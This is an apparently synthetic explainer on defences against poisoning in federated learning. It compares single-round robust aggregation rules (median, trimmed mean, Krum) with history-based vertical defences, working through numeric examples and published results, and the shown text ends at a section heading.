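# Vertical and horizontal defences against poisoning in federated learning

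## Federated training, poisoning and the two directions of filtering

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the many parties who hold it. These parties, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. A central server keeps the model, and each client trains it for a while on its own data and sends back only the resulting change, called an update. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method and introduced its standard algorithm, federated averaging, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, list Google's keyboard, Apple's Siri and WeBank's credit-risk models among the systems that use federated learning.

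Because the server never has access to the data, it can judge a client only by the updates that client sends. A malicious client can exploit this to corrupt the training, which researchers call poisoning. Defences limit the damage, usually by having the server discard suspicious updates or give them less weight. Some defences use only the updates from the current round, while others also use what each client sent earlier. In *How to Defend Against Large-scale Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wang, Wang and Zhang (2024) named the first approach horizontal and the second vertical, and proposed a vertical defence called VERT.

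### One round of federated averaging

Each client $k = 1, \dots, K$ holds $n_k$ training examples. The vector $w^t$ contains all the model's parameters at the start of round $t$. The round has three steps.

1. The server chooses a set of clients $C_t$, often at random, and sends each of them $w^t$.
2. Each chosen client starts from $w^t$ and runs stochastic gradient descent on its own data: it takes small random batches of examples and after each batch shifts the parameters so as to lower the model's error. After a fixed number of passes it has a local model $w_k^t$, and it sends the server the update $g_k^t = w_k^t - w^t$.
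3. The server averages the updates and moves the model by the result:

$$g^t = \sum_{k \in C_t} \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j \in C_t} n_j}\, g_k^t, \qquad w^{t+1} = w^t + \eta\, g^t .$$

Here $\eta$ is the server's learning rate. With $\eta = 1$, the new model is the weighted average of the local models. McMahan and colleagues weight clients by the size of their datasets, as above, while Wang and colleagues give every chosen client the same weight, $1/|C_t|$. Many papers call $g_k^t$ a gradient, although it is one (up to sign and scale) only if the client takes a single step.

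The aggregation rule combines the updates of a round into one change to the model. The plain average is fragile because there is no limit on how far one very large update can pull it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Spatial-temporal Analysis of Local Model Updates* that a single faulty or malicious client can keep the model from converging. Most defences therefore either replace the average in step 3 or filter the updates before it.

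How often the server receives updates from the same client depends on the deployment. Khan and colleagues describe two types. In cross-silo training, there are up to about a hundred clients, typically companies or hospitals, and all of them take part in every round. In cross-device training, there are thousands to billions of phones and similar devices, and the server samples a tiny fraction each round. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, notes that with hundreds of millions of devices and a few thousand per round, the server will probably never sample the same device twice. A defence that needs a client's history therefore has little data to use in cross-device training.

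The distribution of data across clients also matters. Let $f(w)$ be the average loss (error) of model $w$ over all examples and $F_k(w)$ its average over the examples of client $k$. If examples are assigned to clients uniformly at random, then $\mathbb{E}[F_k(w)] = f(w)$, so every client is in expectation solving the same problem. McMahan and colleagues call this the IID case (independent and identically distributed). In the non-IID case, $F_k$ may be an arbitrarily bad approximation of $f$. Data on phones are normally non-IID, since each phone holds one person's photographs and messages. Wang and colleagues simulate both cases by dividing standard image datasets among clients according to a Dirichlet distribution, whose concentration parameter controls how even the shares are. They use 100 for IID data and 0.6 for non-IID data.

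Updates from honest clients vary even with IID data, because each client computes on random batches. Non-IID data add variation that is harder for the server to handle, because an honest client with unusual data sends an unusual update every time. The server cannot determine from one such update whether the data or an attacker made it unusual.

### What malicious clients do

In data poisoning, a malicious client alters its training examples, for instance their labels, and then trains as instructed. In model poisoning, it manipulates its update directly and need not train at all. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* treats data poisoning as a special case of model poisoning because altered data reach the server only as an altered update. A defence that withstands arbitrary updates therefore also withstands poisoned data. The survey conjectures that manipulating updates directly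 is provably stronger than poisoning data, but reports no known formal statement of this. Data poisoning may be open to more attackers, however, since it requires only some influence over how a device collects its data.

Most theoretical work assumes the worst case, in which malicious clients can send any vector. Such clients are called Byzantine, a term from the study of faults in distributed computing.

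Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy, while a targeted attack changes its behaviour only on a few chosen inputs. The best-known targeted attack is the backdoor. In the survey's example, the attacker adds a small visual mark to training images of green cars so that the model learns to label them as birds. The model then makes the same mistake on any picture of a green car with that mark. Some backdoors need no mark, and the model labels all green cars as birds.

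An attack's aim is independent of its point of entry. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) shows that data poisoning can be targeted, when the attacker swaps particular labels, or untargeted, when the attacker shuffles labels at random.

Sources differ on whether backdoors or untargeted attacks are more dangerous. Khan and colleagues rate backdoors as much weaker because they affect only a subset of inputs. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* stresses that backdoors may need fewer malicious clients, and that defences built against untargeted attacks often fail to stop them because overall accuracy stays high. These judgements are compatible, since Khan and colleagues are considering the extent of the damage, while the survey is considering how few clients the attack needs and how hard it is to notice. But a defence with good figures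 for overall accuracy may still let a backdoor through. Wang and colleagues report the highest overall accuracy that the model reaches under each defence. Tabassum and Wu (2026), who defend against backdoors in *STAR-FL*, also report how often the backdoor works, which cannot be calculated from overall accuracy or converted into it.

The malicious fraction $\delta$ is the share of all clients that are malicious, and the honest fraction is $1 - \delta$. When the server samples clients, the malicious share in each round varies around $\delta$. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server samples ten per round, it receives two malicious updates on average, but some rounds will contain none and others four or five.

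### Rows and columns

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) arranges all the updates that the server receives during training in a grid, with one column per client and one row per round.

| | Client 1 | Client 2 | … | Client $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | $g_1^1$ | $g_2^1$ | … | $g_K^1$ |
| Round 2 | $g_1^2$ | $g_2^2$ | … | $g_K^2$ |
| … | … | … | … | … |
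| Round $t$ | $g_1^t$ | $g_2^t$ | … | $g_K^t$ |

If the server samples clients, many cells stay empty. In round $t$ the bottom row arrives, and the server has to decide which of its entries to trust. Wang and colleagues write $C_{opt}^t$ for the set of clients whose updates it keeps. Their *horizontal solution* computes this set from the updates of all clients in the current round:

$$C_{opt}^t = f_{horizontal}\big(\{\, g_k^t \mid k \in C_t \,\}\big).$$

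Their *vertical solution* takes each client separately. It estimates the probability that the client's current update is honest, given that client's updates from the previous $m$ rounds, and keeps the $\kappa$ clients with the highest probabilities:

$$C_{opt}^t = \text{top-}\kappa\,\big\{\, f_{vertical}\big(g_k^t,\ \{g_k^{t-m}, \dots, g_k^{t-1}\}\big) \,\big|\, k \in C_t \big\}.$$

A horizontal defence uses the entries along the bottom row, and a vertical defence uses the entries down a column. The formulas are a little narrower than Wang and colleagues' usage. They count the coordinate-wise median as horizontal, for example, although it selects no clients and instead builds a new vector from the middle value of each parameter. The vertical formula also involves comparing clients. Each score comes from one column, but the server then ranks the scores and has to fix $\kappa$ in advance, which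 amounts to guessing how many honest updates the round contains.

To read down a column, the server must know which client sent each update. Karimireddy and colleagues show formally that if a rule uses only the current round, shuffling the clients within each row of the grid does not change the result, so the client numbers carry no information. They matter only when the server follows a client from one round to the next. Following clients this way weakens privacy. McMahan and colleagues originally presented federated averaging as having the advantage that the server need not keep updates after applying them or know who sent them, so clients could even use an anonymising network such as Tor. A server that keeps a labelled history of every client gives up both protections. For this reason, Li and colleagues designed their defence to work without client identities.

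The names are easily confused with an older pair of terms. *Aegis* (2021) describes horizontal federated learning as training across samples of the same kind on different devices, and vertical federated learning as training across different kinds of data in different silos. A bank and a shop, for example, might hold different facts about the same customers in the vertical arrangement. The older distinction is about how data are divided among clients and has nothing to do with rounds or history. Tabassum and Wu, for instance, work entirely within horizontal federated learning, but they check each client against its own earlier updates, which is a vertical test in the sense used here. They call the two directions of filtering "spatial" and "temporal", as Li and colleagues did five years earlier.

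The field has no standard vocabulary. Khan and colleagues classify defences by how they process updates, what the server knows and the stage at which they act. They do not classify defences by their use of history, so they group FLDetector, which depends on it, with defences that test each round separately.

### Other clients or the client's own past

The terms horizontal and vertical describe which cells of the grid a defence uses, but not whether it compares a client with other clients or with the client's own past. Classifying defences by both the cells they use and the comparison they make gives three families.

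The oldest approach compares clients with each other within one round. Krum, a typical method, adds up the distances from each update to its nearest neighbours in that round and keeps the update, or the few updates, with the smallest total, so it discards updates far from the rest. Krum keeps no record between rounds, so rejecting a client in one round does not affect how it treats that client in the next.

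A server can also compare clients with one another on their accumulated history. The method here is worker momentum, which Karimireddy and colleagues analysed. Each client keeps a running average of its gradients,

$$m_k^t = (1 - \beta)\, g_k^t + \beta\, m_k^{t-1},$$

where $g_k^t$ is now a single gradient and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly older ones fade. The client sends $m_k^t$ in place of $g_k^t$, and the server applies an ordinary aggregation rule across the clients. Neither definition from Wang and colleagues describes this well. The rule works along a row, yet every entry in the row sums up a column. *FedCut* (2022) belongs to the same family and keeps the history on the server: it builds one graph per round, in which the clients are the nodes and the similarity of their updates gives the weight of each link, and analyses the whole sequence of graphs together.

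The remaining family of defences compares what a client sends with its own history. FLDetector uses that history to predict what the client should send and, according to *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025), flags the client if what it sends differs significantly from the prediction over multiple rounds. VERT works on the same principle, with a small neural network as the predictor. Wang and colleagues call FLDetector, which dates from 2022, the earliest vertical solution. That is true at most within this family, since Karimireddy and colleagues cite a 2018 method that used history to compare clients with one another.

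A server can also compare a client with its own past behaviour without using its updates. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) has the server track the loss that each client reports and treat sudden jumps or long periods without change as warning signs. This takes far less storage than keeping whole updates, but the server has to trust the losses that clients report. Karimireddy and colleagues had raised the same objection to earlier reputation schemes, which rely on clients to report correct statistics.

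Each family is a kind of comparison, and a defence may use more than one. *STAR-FL* groups the updates of a round by similarity and also tests each client against its own running average. The temporal check of Li and colleagues compares the aggregate of the whole round with a running average of earlier aggregates, and the server discards the round if the two point in opposite directions. This check fits none of the three families. It can catch a sudden change in the model without any record of individual clients, but it cannot identify which clients caused the change.

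The choice between these comparisons depends on the timing of the attack and the fraction of clients that are malicious. Timing covers both the round in which malicious updates begin and whether they then come in every round. A client may behave honestly until someone takes it over, as Li and colleagues note, or it may be malicious from the start. In Tabassum and Wu's experiments, malicious clients poison their data only every third round. Timing matters most when the server compares a client with its own past, because the server has to be able to trust that past. The malicious fraction matters most when the server compares clients with each other, because the honest updates have to set the standard, and the obvious limit is one half. Researchers assume very different fractions. Li and colleagues write that production systems usually keep it below 1 per cent, but they test at about 34 per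 cent to make differences visible. Khan and colleagues use 20 per cent, and Wang and colleagues use 80 and 90 per cent.

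## Filtering within a single round

The server compares the clients in a single round with each other to estimate the average of the honest updates without knowing which updates are honest. Suppose $n$ updates $x_1, \dots, x_n$ arrive and $b$ of them are malicious, so the malicious fraction is $\delta = b/n$. Let $\bar x$ be the average of the $n-b$ honest updates. A robust aggregation rule replaces the plain average of all $n$ updates with an estimate that stays close to $\bar x$.

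In a model with a single parameter, seven honest clients might send updates of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, while three malicious clients each send −5. The honest average is 1.0, but the plain average of all ten is $(7-15)/10 = -0.8$, so a server using it would move the parameter in the wrong direction.

### Median, trimmed mean, Krum and Multi-Krum

The coordinate-wise median handles each parameter $j$ separately. The server sorts the $n$ values that the clients sent for that parameter and takes the middle one, or the midpoint of the two middle ones if $n$ is even:

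$$[\mathrm{CM}(x_1,\dots,x_n)]_j = \mathrm{median}\big([x_1]_j,\dots,[x_n]_j\big).$$

In the example, the fifth and sixth values in sorted order are 0.8 and 0.9, so the median is 0.85. It would still be 0.85 if the malicious clients had sent −5,000,000.

The coordinate-wise trimmed mean also sorts the values of each parameter. The server then drops the $b$ smallest and the $b$ largest and averages the rest:

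$$[\mathrm{TM}(x_1,\dots,x_n)]_j = \frac{1}{n-2b}\sum_{i=b+1}^{n-b} [x]_{(i),j},$$

where $[x]_{(i),j}$ is the $i$-th smallest value of parameter $j$. Dropping three values at each end leaves 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, whose average is again 0.85. The result is below 1.0 because the server does not know which side the attack comes from, so it also drops the honest values 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) recommends both rules as simple, fast and accurate for models with few parameters.

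Krum, which *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) introduced, compares whole vectors. Khan and colleagues call the first kind of filtering dimension-wise and the second vector-wise. A median can combine values from many clients into a vector that none of them sent, whereas Krum always outputs one of the updates it received. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) sets out the procedure:

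1. For each update $x_i$, the server computes the squared distance to every other update.
2. It adds up the $n-b-2$ smallest of these distances to get a score,
$$s_i = \sum_{j:\, i \to j} \|x_i - x_j\|^2,$$
where $i \to j$ means that $x_j$ is among the $n-b-2$ updates closest to $x_i$.
3. It outputs the update with the lowest score.

In the example, each score is the sum of five squared distances. The five nearest neighbours of 1.0 are 0.9 and 1.1, then 0.8 and 1.2, then either 0.7 or 1.3, so its score is $2(0.01)+2(0.04)+0.09 = 0.19$. The values 0.9 and 1.1 also score 0.19, and Krum picks one of these three. The next lowest score is 0.31, for 0.8 and 1.2. Each malicious update has two neighbours at distance zero, but its other three are honest values almost six units away, so its score is about 101.

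Krum counts only the nearest neighbours because two malicious clients could exploit a rule that chose the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. That rule selects the update nearest the plain average, and *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* shows that one malicious client can pull the average away while the other sends a vector at the place where the average ends up. Under Krum, a far-off vector does not enter the scores of the honest updates. A malicious update has at most $b-1$ malicious neighbours, so its score must include at least $n-2b-1$ distances to honest updates, and it can win only by lying close to them. Krum needs $n \geq 2b+3$, which means at least nine clients in the example.

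Krum keeps one update and discards the rest, so its output carries all the noise of a single client. Multi-Krum reduces this noise by averaging the $q$ updates with the lowest scores. In the example, it averages 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 with $q=3$ and all the honest values with $q=7$, and both averages are exactly 1.0. The method has several versions. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) analyses one that scores every update once, using $n-b-1$ neighbours instead of $n-b-2$. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes another, in which the server runs Krum repeatedly and removes the selected update from the pool each time.

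The rules also differ in running time. For a model with $d$ parameters, the median and the trimmed mean take time proportional to $dn\log n$, and Krum takes time proportional to $dn^2$ because it compares every pair of clients. Krum needed at most 0.3 seconds with the 30 clients that Yue and colleagues simulated, so the difference matters only when a round has many more clients.

### How far the output can be from the honest average

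Recent theory measures all these rules by one definition, which comes from *Fixing by Mixing* (2023). An aggregation rule $R$ is robust with constant $c$ if, for every possible set $H$ of $n-b$ honest updates,

$$\|R(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar x\|^2 \;\le\; c \cdot \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\|x_i-\bar x\|^2 .$$

An aggregation rule is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, with up to $f$ malicious clients, the squared distance between its output and the mean of the honest updates is at most $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest updates. This bound does not depend on the malicious updates, so it holds however extreme they are. If all honest clients send the same vector, the variance is zero and the rule must return that vector.

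The honest updates in the example have a spread of 0.04. The median and the trimmed mean are off by 0.15, so their squared error is 0.56 times the spread. Krum is off by at most 0.1, so its squared error is at most 0.25 times the spread. The plain average is off by 1.8, so its squared error is 81 times the spread, and no constant multiple of the spread bounds it in general because the error grows with whatever the malicious clients send.

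The proven constants are much larger than these ratios because they cover the worst case. *Fixing by Mixing* proves the constant for a variant of Krum that counts slightly more neighbours. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) lists it alongside the other two.

| Rule | Constant $c$ | Value at $\delta = 0.3$ | Limit as $\delta \to 0$ |
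|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | $6\left(1+\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\right)$ | 10.5 | 6 |
| Median | $4\left(1+\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\right)^2$ | 12.3 | 4 |
| Trimmed mean | $\frac{6\delta}{1-2\delta}\left(1+\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\right)$ | 7.9 | 0 |

All three bounds grow without limit as $\delta$ approaches one half. With no malicious clients, the trimmed mean trims nothing and equals the plain average, but the bounds for Krum and the median still allow an error several times the spread. Karimireddy and colleagues use a stricter definition of robustness that rules out this error. If the expected squared distance between two honest updates is at most $\rho^2$, the expected squared error must be at most a constant times $\delta\rho^2$, and therefore zero when $\delta$ is zero. They also show that no rule can guarantee an error below order $\delta\rho^2$, even with infinitely many clients, because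 the server cannot tell which updates are honest.

The number of parameters, $d$, does not appear in either definition, because the spread adds up the variation in all of them. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) instead measures variation along the single worst direction, with standard deviation $\sigma$. If nothing else is known about the honest updates, the error of the median and the trimmed mean is of order $\sigma\sqrt{\delta d}$, while the best possible is $\sigma\sqrt{\delta}$. For a model with a million parameters, the factor $\sqrt d$ is a thousand. More elaborate estimators avoid this factor, but Karimireddy and colleagues object that many of them take time quadratic in the number of parameters.

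The amount of data on each client matters too. For IID data with $N$ examples per client, *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) shows that the trimmed mean reaches an error of order

$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt N} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nN}},$$

up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible order. The median needs weaker assumptions, but its bound has an additional term $1/N$. Adding clients shrinks the second term above and leaves $1/N$ as it was, so a median over a great many phones with little data each may keep an error that more phones would not remove.

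Krum's original guarantee is harder to use than these bounds. It requires the noise in an honest gradient to be small compared with the true gradient, and the limit depends on $n$ and $b$. With ten clients, three of them malicious, the formula in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* requires the variance to be below 1/83 of the squared length of the true gradient. In the worked example the ratio is about 1/25, so the proof does not apply, although Krum gives a good answer there. The condition also becomes harder to meet as training goes on, since the true gradient shrinks towards zero while the noise from random batches does not. Karimireddy and colleagues make the same complaint about most rules of this kind, saying that their convergence proofs, where they exist, usually depend on extremely large batches or other unrealistic assumptions.

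### Advantages of judging each round on its own

Despite these gaps in the theory, a rule that uses only the current round has practical advantages over a history-based defence. It works at full strength from the first round, when no client has a history, and it may be the only kind of filtering available in cross-device training.

Filtering within a single round requires no storage between rounds. A server that keeps the last ten updates from each of 100 clients for a model with a million parameters must store a billion numbers, whereas the median requires only the current round's updates. Clients can also stay anonymous, and a malicious client gains nothing by returning under a new name.

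With single-round filtering, a client that recovers from a fault or an intrusion regains its influence immediately. History-based methods that exclude clients need a rule for how long exclusion lasts. Karimireddy and colleagues discuss one such method, Safeguard. It either removes suspects permanently, which they consider very risky, or clears its list of suspects at fixed intervals, which makes the results sensitive to the length of the interval. They add that Safeguard filters each round with information from the previous one, so a malicious client can get one enormous update into the model before the server excludes it. Krum and the median would neutralise that update in the round it arrived.

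Because the server filters each round without using information from earlier rounds, a client can repeat the same small distortion indefinitely.

### Failures without any attacker

Single-round rules can also damage training when every client is honest. Karimireddy and colleagues call the median, Krum and similar rules "middle-seekers" because they pick a value near the centre of the updates and discount updates far from it. This centre differs from the average unless the honest updates are spread fairly evenly around one peak.

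Their simplest counterexample has an odd number of honest clients, each of which sends +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true average is 0. The median is whichever value the majority sent, and Krum can only output a value it received, so both return +1 or −1 however many clients take part. A slight imbalance makes the error systematic. If 51 per cent of a very large number of clients send +1, the average is 0.02, but the median is 1. The plain average gets more accurate as clients are added, but these rules do not.

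The median can also differ from the average when a distribution has one peak but is skewed. The second counterexample has values of at least 1 with density $3x^{-4}$, so most lie near 1 and a few are much larger. The average is 1.5 and the median is $2^{1/3} \approx 1.26$, because the rare large values raise the average but hardly affect the median. This gap remains even with infinitely many samples. Karimireddy and colleagues also prove that the median and Krum almost surely never reach the optimum on some simple convex training problems that ordinary averaging solves, for any number of clients and with no attacker.

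They then produced the same failure in a real training run on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits in ten classes. They removed images so that each class had half as many as the one before, which left about half the data in the first class and a quarter in the second. They shuffled the remaining images and divided them equally among 16 clients, so the data were IID, and each client computed its gradient on a single image. In a typical round, about 12 of the 16 gradients therefore came from the two largest classes. Gradients from the same class resemble each other, so the other four looked like outliers. With the median or Krum, the model learned only the two largest classes.

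The model's accuracy was about 75 per cent, which matches the share of those two classes in the test images, since the test set had the same imbalance. This figure overstates the model's performance, because a model that recognises only two of the ten digits would score about 20 per cent on a test set with equal classes.

The trimmed mean did not fail in this run, but this is only weak evidence in its favour. According to the paper's appendix, the server trimmed a fraction equal to $\delta$, which was zero, so the rule was presumably identical to the plain average. A real server does not know that all its clients are honest, and if it trimmed several values at each end as a precaution, it would probably remove much of what the rare classes contribute.

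How often such failures occur depends on the training set-up. Karimireddy and colleagues think the median and Krum may be adequate for standard image recognition with large batches, because averaging over many images makes the noise nearly Gaussian, and the centre of a Gaussian distribution is also its average. They advise caution with small batches, imbalanced classes and language data.

### What non-IID data adds

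In the MNIST run, the imbalance was within each client's data, so larger batches would have reduced it. With non-IID data, the imbalance is between clients. If one hospital holds nearly all the cases of a rare disease, a larger batch only makes its update stand out more. A rule that discards outliers will then reject that hospital's update in every round, and the global model will learn nothing from its cases.

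Let $G^2$ be an upper limit on the spread of the honest clients' gradients. Wang, Sheng and colleagues analyse training in which clients send running averages of their gradients and the rule is robust with constant $c$. They bound the average squared gradient of the honest clients' loss, which would be zero at a perfect solution. One part of the bound shrinks as the number of rounds grows, but the other part, $36\,c\,G^2$, does not. They also quote a lower limit of $\tfrac14\delta G^2$ that applies to any method. Some error from non-IID data is therefore unavoidable once there are malicious clients, and a rule with a large $c$ may add to it.

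The same researchers measured how quickly the older rules degrade. They trained on MNIST with 20 clients, six of them malicious. They sorted a varying share of the images by label before handing them out, and distributed the rest at random. The table gives the final accuracy in per cent under two attacks. In the first, malicious updates were seven times as long as the honest average. The second was a bit-flipping attack with updates no larger than honest ones. Random guessing gives about 10 per cent.

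| Rule | Large updates, 50% sorted | 60% | 70% | Bit-flipping, 50% sorted | 60% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 86.8 | 52.8 | 9.2 | 91.1 | 75.7 | 36.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 75.4 | 75.0 | 15.5 | 82.7 | 33.6 | 10.3 |
| Krum | 93.8 | 93.6 | 90.3 | 50.3 | 10.4 | 10.2 |

The median produces a usable model when the sorted share is 50 per cent, but one no better than guessing at 70 per cent. Krum withstands the large updates but fails under bit-flipping. Some middling figures average very different runs. Krum's 50.3, for example, has a standard deviation of 40 points, so some runs succeeded and others failed completely. Clients in these experiments sent running averages of their gradients, with a momentum of 0.99. Although the server applied its rule to one round at a time, the vectors it compared already combined gradients from many rounds, so the results may not apply to a defence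 with no memory.

MNIST may also make the rules look better than they are. Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers on defences and found that about 30 per cent tested only on MNIST, which they consider intrinsically robust to poisoning. Krum, for example, reached 95.8 per cent accuracy on MNIST with five of 20 clients sending random noise. Wang, Sheng and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a harder set of colour photographs, with only two of 25 clients sending noise and 40 per cent of the images sorted. Krum reached 52.6 per cent, against 67.2 for the median and 71.1 for the trimmed mean. Random noise is easy to recognise, so the attack is unlikely to explain the gap. A more likely cause is that Krum uses only one client's update per round and ignores the data of all the other honest clients.

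One remedy, bucketing, makes the updates more alike before the server applies a familiar aggregation rule. The server divides the updates into small random groups and passes the average of each group to the rule. This smooths out differences between honest clients, but one malicious update corrupts its group's average. With groups of two, the fraction of malicious clients that a rule can tolerate falls from one half to one quarter in the worst case. In the MNIST tests with half the images sorted, bucketing failed when more than four of the 20 clients were malicious, while the same rules without it tolerated at least six.

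Nearest-neighbour mixing replaces each update with the average of its $n-b$ nearest neighbours, including itself. It kept accuracy high with nine malicious clients out of 20 at the same level of sorting, but it too failed when six clients were malicious and more than 80 per cent of the images were sorted. Wang, Sheng and colleagues suggest that honest updates are then so far apart that some of their nearest neighbours are malicious.

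### Newer rules

Yue and colleagues compared defences on three non-IID datasets, with 30 clients over 100 rounds, and found that none was consistently best. Newer methods did not always beat older ones. SignGuard, which analyses the signs of the updates, clips their length and groups them, sometimes did no better than Krum against a simple attack that reverses signs. Yue and colleagues propose running several rules in every round and keeping the result that gives the lowest loss on 100 examples held by the server. On average over the attacks they tried, this kept the drop in accuracy well below 10 percentage points, even with 30 to 50 per cent of the clients malicious. The method needs trustworthy data on the server, and on CIFAR-10 it took 1.33 seconds, compared with 0.30 for Krum.

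A different idea is to let training itself determine how much each client counts. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, argue that existing defences go wrong after the filtering step, when they give all remaining clients equal weight. If the filter has removed some of the clients that hold a certain label, equal weights leave that label underrepresented. Their method, FedLAW, treats the weights $a_k$ as unknowns and looks for the model and the weights together:

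$$\min_{w,\,a}\ \sum_k a_k F_k(w), \qquad a_k \ge 0,\quad \sum_k a_k = 1 .$$

Two further constraints stop a few clients from dominating training. No client's weight may exceed a cap, and only a fixed number of weights may be nonzero, so the server always excludes some clients. In each training step, clients first send their gradients, and the server combines these with the current client weights into a provisional model. Clients then report their loss and gradient on that model. The server raises the weight of clients whose first gradient points the same way as the new weighted average and lowers the weight of clients that report a high loss. It then sets the smallest weights to zero and updates the model.

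Parsa and colleagues tested FedLAW with 200 clients, 10 to 40 per cent of them malicious. On CIFAR-10 with moderately non-IID data and 40 per cent of the clients training on false labels, it reached 70.5 per cent accuracy. The best competitor, Bulyan, which selects updates with Krum and then refines them with a median, reached 62.2 per cent. With strongly non-IID data and 40 per cent of the clients reversing their gradients, FedLAW's lead was smaller, at 59.4 per cent against 56.2. Against small, well-hidden perturbations, it only matched the strongest older defence.

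Not all of these gains come from single-round filtering, because the weights carry over from one step to the next. The server therefore has to recognise its clients between steps. The weights usually settle within the first 20 rounds. The server also relies on losses reported by clients, which malicious clients can fake, although the paper includes a separate proof for that case.

The rule that Wang, Sheng and colleagues proposed in 2026 stays closer to the original idea. The plain average is the point $v$ that minimises the sum of squared distances to all updates. Squared distance grows so fast that one remote update can dominate the sum. They replace it with a truncated quadratic, which stops growing at a threshold $\tau$:

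$$\phi(r) = \begin{cases} r^2/2 & \text{if } r \le \tau,\\ \tau^2/2 & \text{if } r > \tau. \end{cases}$$

An update beyond the threshold adds the same amount wherever it lies, so it exerts no pull on $v$. The server starts from some estimate and repeatedly moves it towards the updates within distance $\tau$:

$$v \leftarrow v + \frac1n \sum_{i:\ \|x_i - v\| \le \tau} (x_i - v).$$

It sets the threshold $\tau$ from the median of the updates and their typical distance from that median. In the worked example, the median is 0.85 and the threshold is about 0.46, which includes all seven honest values and excludes the three malicious ones. The estimate moves from 0.85 to 0.955, then to 0.987, and converges to 1.0, the honest average. The median and the trimmed mean do not reach 1.0 because they discard honest values on one side to offset malicious ones on the other.

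On MNIST, with six of 20 clients malicious, the truncated rule's accuracy fell from 96.4 to 95.8 per cent against the large updates as the share of sorted images rose from 50 to 70 per cent, and from 95.4 to 93.8 per cent against bit-flipping. On CIFAR-10, with four of 25 clients malicious and 40 per cent of the images sorted, its lowest accuracy over six attacks was 68.2 per cent, compared with 51.2 per cent for the median, 46.8 per cent for the trimmed mean and 39.9 per cent for Krum.

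The case for the truncated rule rests on the experiments, because the proven constant does not explain its advantage. That constant is $4\delta/\big(1-2\sqrt{\delta(1-\delta)}\big)$, or about 14.4 at $\delta = 0.3$, which is worse than the bound for the trimmed mean. The paper proves the same constant for the Huber rule, which limits the influence of a distant update without removing it, yet the Huber rule fell to 9.8 per cent under bit-flipping in the same MNIST tests.

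In those experiments, the threshold filter did worse than the Huber rule against some attacks. When malicious clients hid small perturbations within the spread of the honest updates, the filter reached 93.4 per cent accuracy on MNIST with half the images sorted, compared with 95.1 per cent for the Huber rule. With 70 per cent sorted, the filter reached 92.1 per cent and the Huber rule 94.0. The filter probably did worse because it gives full weight to malicious updates inside its threshold and discards honest updates that fall outside it because the client's data is unusual.

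## Small biases that a single round cannot reveal

Small perturbations that stay within the spread of the honest updates are a problem for every rule that filters one round at a time. Each one changes the model very little, but if malicious clients push in the same direction every round, the changes add up and can move the model far from where honest training would have taken it. Karimireddy and colleagues call this a time-coupled attack, and it is the main argument for using information from earlier rounds.

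### A bias inside the noise

Suppose a model has one parameter and the true gradient is 0.1. The loss rises with the parameter, so the server should lower the parameter. Each of 80 honest clients computes its gradient on a random batch and sends 0.1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. Another 20 clients are malicious and each send −0.9.

The malicious value is one standard deviation below the true gradient. If the noise is Gaussian, about 13 honest clients send something even lower in a typical round, so an update of −0.9 gives the server no reason for suspicion. Yet the expected average of all 100 updates is

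$$0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times (-0.9) = -0.10 .$$

The median does worse. Fifty updates lie below it, of which 20 are malicious and 30 are honest. It is therefore the value that 30 of the 80 honest updates fall below, about −0.22. A trimmed mean that drops 20 values at each end gives about −0.21. All three results have the wrong sign, so the server raises the parameter when it should lower it.

Twenty identical values might look suspicious together, but the malicious values do not have to be identical for the attack to work. If they varied around −0.9 as much as honest values vary around 0.1, the average would still be −0.10 and the median about −0.08.

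More rounds do not correct the error. If the true gradient stayed at 0.1 for 100 rounds, the true gradients would add up to 10, but the averages would add up to about −10. Random noise would shift that total by only about 0.9, because independent errors largely cancel.

A record of each client's gradients across rounds would expose the attack. After 25 rounds, an honest client's gradients add up to 2.5, give or take 5, while a malicious client's add up to −22.5. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020), which introduced Safeguard, describes the general pattern, in which a malicious client's total drifts away in proportion to $T$ over $T$ rounds, whereas honest totals spread out only in proportion to $\sqrt T$.

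The damage depends on how large the true gradient is compared with the noise. Malicious clients that stay one standard deviation below the true gradient lower the average by 0.2. Early in training, when the gradient might be 1, the server would still compute 0.8 and make good progress. Once the gradient has fallen to 0.2, the average is zero and training stalls short of the optimum.

### An error floor for rules that ignore client labels

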